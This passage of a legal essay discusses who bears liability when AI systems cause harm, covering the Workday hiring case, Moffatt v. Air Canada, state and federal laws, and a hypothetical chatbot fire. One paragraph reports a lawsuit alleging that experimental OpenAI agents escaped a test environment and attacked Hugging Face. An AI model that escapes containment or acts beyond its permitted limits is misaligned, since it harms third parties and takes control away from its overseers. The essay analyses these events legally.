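In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed him to pursue the claim that Workday was such an agent, because employers had allegedly handed the job of rejecting applicants to its software. A company that sells a spreadsheet would not be an agent, even if an employer used the spreadsheet to sort candidates. The ruling reaches a mid-chain company that New York City's hiring law does not cover.

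Neither side has won Mobley's case against Workday yet, and Mobley's theory treats Workday as an agent. Some accounts overstate the ruling, such as Hilbert's, which says the court held a company liable as the principal, the party on whose behalf an agent acts. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) correctly describes the ruling as permission for the claim to go ahead. In June 2026, the court again refused to dismiss claims against Workday, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026).

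Workday and the applicants now disagree over who can sue together. In May 2025, the judge provisionally let applicants join a group claim for age discrimination, and more than 15,000 did. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked her to break up that group and to reject nationwide groups for race, sex, age and disability claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes Workday's description of itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives the hearing date as March 9, 2027.

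Workday's arguments rely heavily on the number of companies involved. Two different companies built the three features at issue, and each of more than 11,500 customers decides which features to switch on and how. To belong to the group bringing the age claim, an applicant must show that the software scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, and Workday says there is no evidence that it did. Some of the differences between employers are real, but applicants cannot see which features an employer used. Without records from Workday or its customers, they may be unable to prove that they belong in the case.

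Agency would be much harder to extend to a model provider. If Workday rented a language model to read resumes, the provider would have agreed to process text for Workday, not to reject applicants for any employer, and it would probably not know that the employers existed. Hilbert likewise finds that agency law deals well with the company that deploys an AI system but may not reach the one that trained it.

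The principle is simpler for a deployer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The decision does not bind American courts, but few of them would probably accept that argument.

### State laws, a state lawsuit and federal bills

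Since January 2026, a California statute has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from claiming as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This covers the model provider, the integrator and the deployer. Each can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that it could not have foreseen it, or that others, including the other two companies, share the blame. Since October 2026, according to Mills, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defense against discrimination claims.

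On November 16, 2026, California also sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that experimental OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state accuses the company of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) adds that the state considers the company's safety claims deceptive.

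This case has no intermediary, because OpenAI was running its own models for its own purposes. But neither claim requires a contract with the people harmed, so if the state wins, another prosecutor might try the same approach against a provider whose model does damage through a customer's product. Unlike OpenAI here, that provider could argue in its defense that somebody else chose how the model was used.

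Congress has passed no comparable law. In early December 2026, the newsletter Transformer described three main proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would both set up a federal regulator for the most advanced models, and Schiff's would require companies to get approval before releasing one. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is more relevant to supply chains. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which might include someone like the courier. None of the three would override stronger state laws. An older Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act of September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue both developers and deployers. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will have to start again.

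### A battery fire under both systems

Suppose the software firm adds a feature that lets its chatbot control customers' battery chargers. The shop offers the feature under the software firm's brand. A shopper asks the chatbot to charge her battery overnight, and it starts the charger even though the manufacturer has recalled the battery. A fire burns her hands and destroys her kitchen, at a cost of 100,000 euros or dollars. The battery's manufacturer has gone out of business. Because the chatbot started the charger itself, nobody can argue that it supplied only information.

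In an EU country that has adopted the new rules, she would claim first against the software firm, as the product's manufacturer. She would not need to show that the firm was careless. A court can make the firm disclose its logs. The court could also presume a defect, because starting a charger on a recalled battery looks like an obvious malfunction. The shop is only a distributor, so it can avoid liability under the directive by naming the software firm. If the shop had sold the feature under its own brand, it would be liable as a manufacturer.

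In the United States, she would probably sue everyone involved for negligence and for selling a defective product. Her lawyers could demand far more documents than most European courts would order. For the defect claim, though, she would first have to persuade the court that the chatbot is a product, and state courts have not settled whether software counts as one. The terms she accepted when she installed the feature might also require her to go to private arbitration.

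Whether she can reach the model provider depends on what went wrong.

| Cause | EU directive | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The model received the recall notice and ignored it | Software firm liable; provider too if the court finds the model defective | Much the same, if the court treats software as a product |
| The firm never connected the recall list | Firm liable; provider can blame the firm's design | Firm liable; provider probably not, unless it helped design the feature |
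| The shop forgot to pass on the notice | Firm still liable if a safe product would have checked for itself; shop only under national law on carelessness | Shop liable for carelessness; firm possibly liable for its design |

The systems differ most if the software firm is bankrupt. Suppose a court finds all three companies liable for the shopper's $100,000 loss and assigns 60 percent of the blame to the firm, 30 percent to the provider and 10 percent to the shop. Some American states would make each company pay only its own share, so the shopper would collect $40,000. In other states, and from companies liable under the EU directive, she could collect the full amount from any one company that can pay.

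The provider would then bear the firm's share. If the firm were solvent and had paid first, it could try to recover 30 percent from the provider, but the provider's standard terms would probably cap that claim. The EU directive protects the victim from such terms but lets the companies enforce them against each other.

### Who should bear more of the burden

The argument for placing more liability on model providers is that many products share a model, so one fix by the provider can protect the customers of thousands of shops, while each shop's precautions protect only its own. Providers also know most about how their models fail, and they are usually the companies with enough money to compensate a victim.

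A provider cannot see that its model is about to control a charger, let alone that the battery is on a recall list. If it had to pay for every resulting accident, it might raise prices or drop small customers, as large banks did. A software firm that no longer paid for its own mistakes would also have less reason to connect its product to the recall list.

Others would start with the deployer, because it decides to use AI and knows what for. It is also the company the victim can identify. In *Moffatt*, the passenger did not have to learn who built the chatbot. The deployer can recover its loss from its suppliers, and it has a reason to choose careful ones. But in practice, a bicycle shop has little chance of negotiating with its suppliers' supplier. Blycha and colleagues add that deployers may avoid AI agents altogether if they are liable without fault but have no practical way to manage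 or insure the risk.

The third approach gives each party a share of responsibility that matches what it knew and controlled. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes this approach and argues that placing the whole burden on one party would make it answer for things it could neither know nor control. In regulated industries such as banking, the paper still proposes that the business using the AI remain primarily responsible.

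Hilbert proposes a similar division based on intention. He argues that an AI system's output comes from layers of human choices about what to optimize, how to train the model, where to deploy it, what to ask it, and whether to monitor the results. A court would trace the harm through those layers and give each party a share of the liability according to how specific its choices were and how well it could have foreseen the harm. In the battery case, the decision to let a chatbot control chargers is far more specific than the decision to train a language model, so the software firm would bear most of the loss.

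The method works less well when the cause was something nobody chose. The software firm forgot to include the recall list. A court can ask whether the firm should have remembered, but that is the ordinary test for carelessness, and considering intention adds little to it. Hilbert also admits that his framework does not settle how large each share should be when many companies build one system, which is what a bicycle shop and its suppliers would be arguing about.

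Liability can also depend on whether the harm was foreseeable. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* cites the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who suggests that many AI errors are unforeseeable unless people can explain how the system works. If so, each company might escape liability by showing that it could not have predicted the particular mistake. Blycha and colleagues have a good answer: the law generally requires only that a company could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. Anyone who connects a chatbot to a charger can foresee a fire, even without knowing which shopper's battery will burn.

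A rule based on knowledge can also reward a company for not knowing. A provider that stores no conversations and never asks what its customers build would face less liability than one that investigates. Courts would therefore need to ask what a company should have known, given what it could have learned with reasonable effort. Asking about a customer's product at sign-up takes little effort compared with reading every conversation.

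Working out who knew what takes years of litigation, and an injured person should not have to wait for it. The EU's joint liability is attractive because the victim can collect from one liable company, which then has to recover the other companies' shares itself. However, a model provider's liability cap can limit that recovery and leave a small software firm paying for the model's faults. The directive lets a very small maker of software components agree with its customer that the customer will not seek repayment from it, but in most AI supply chains the firm that needs protection is the customer of a much larger component maker.
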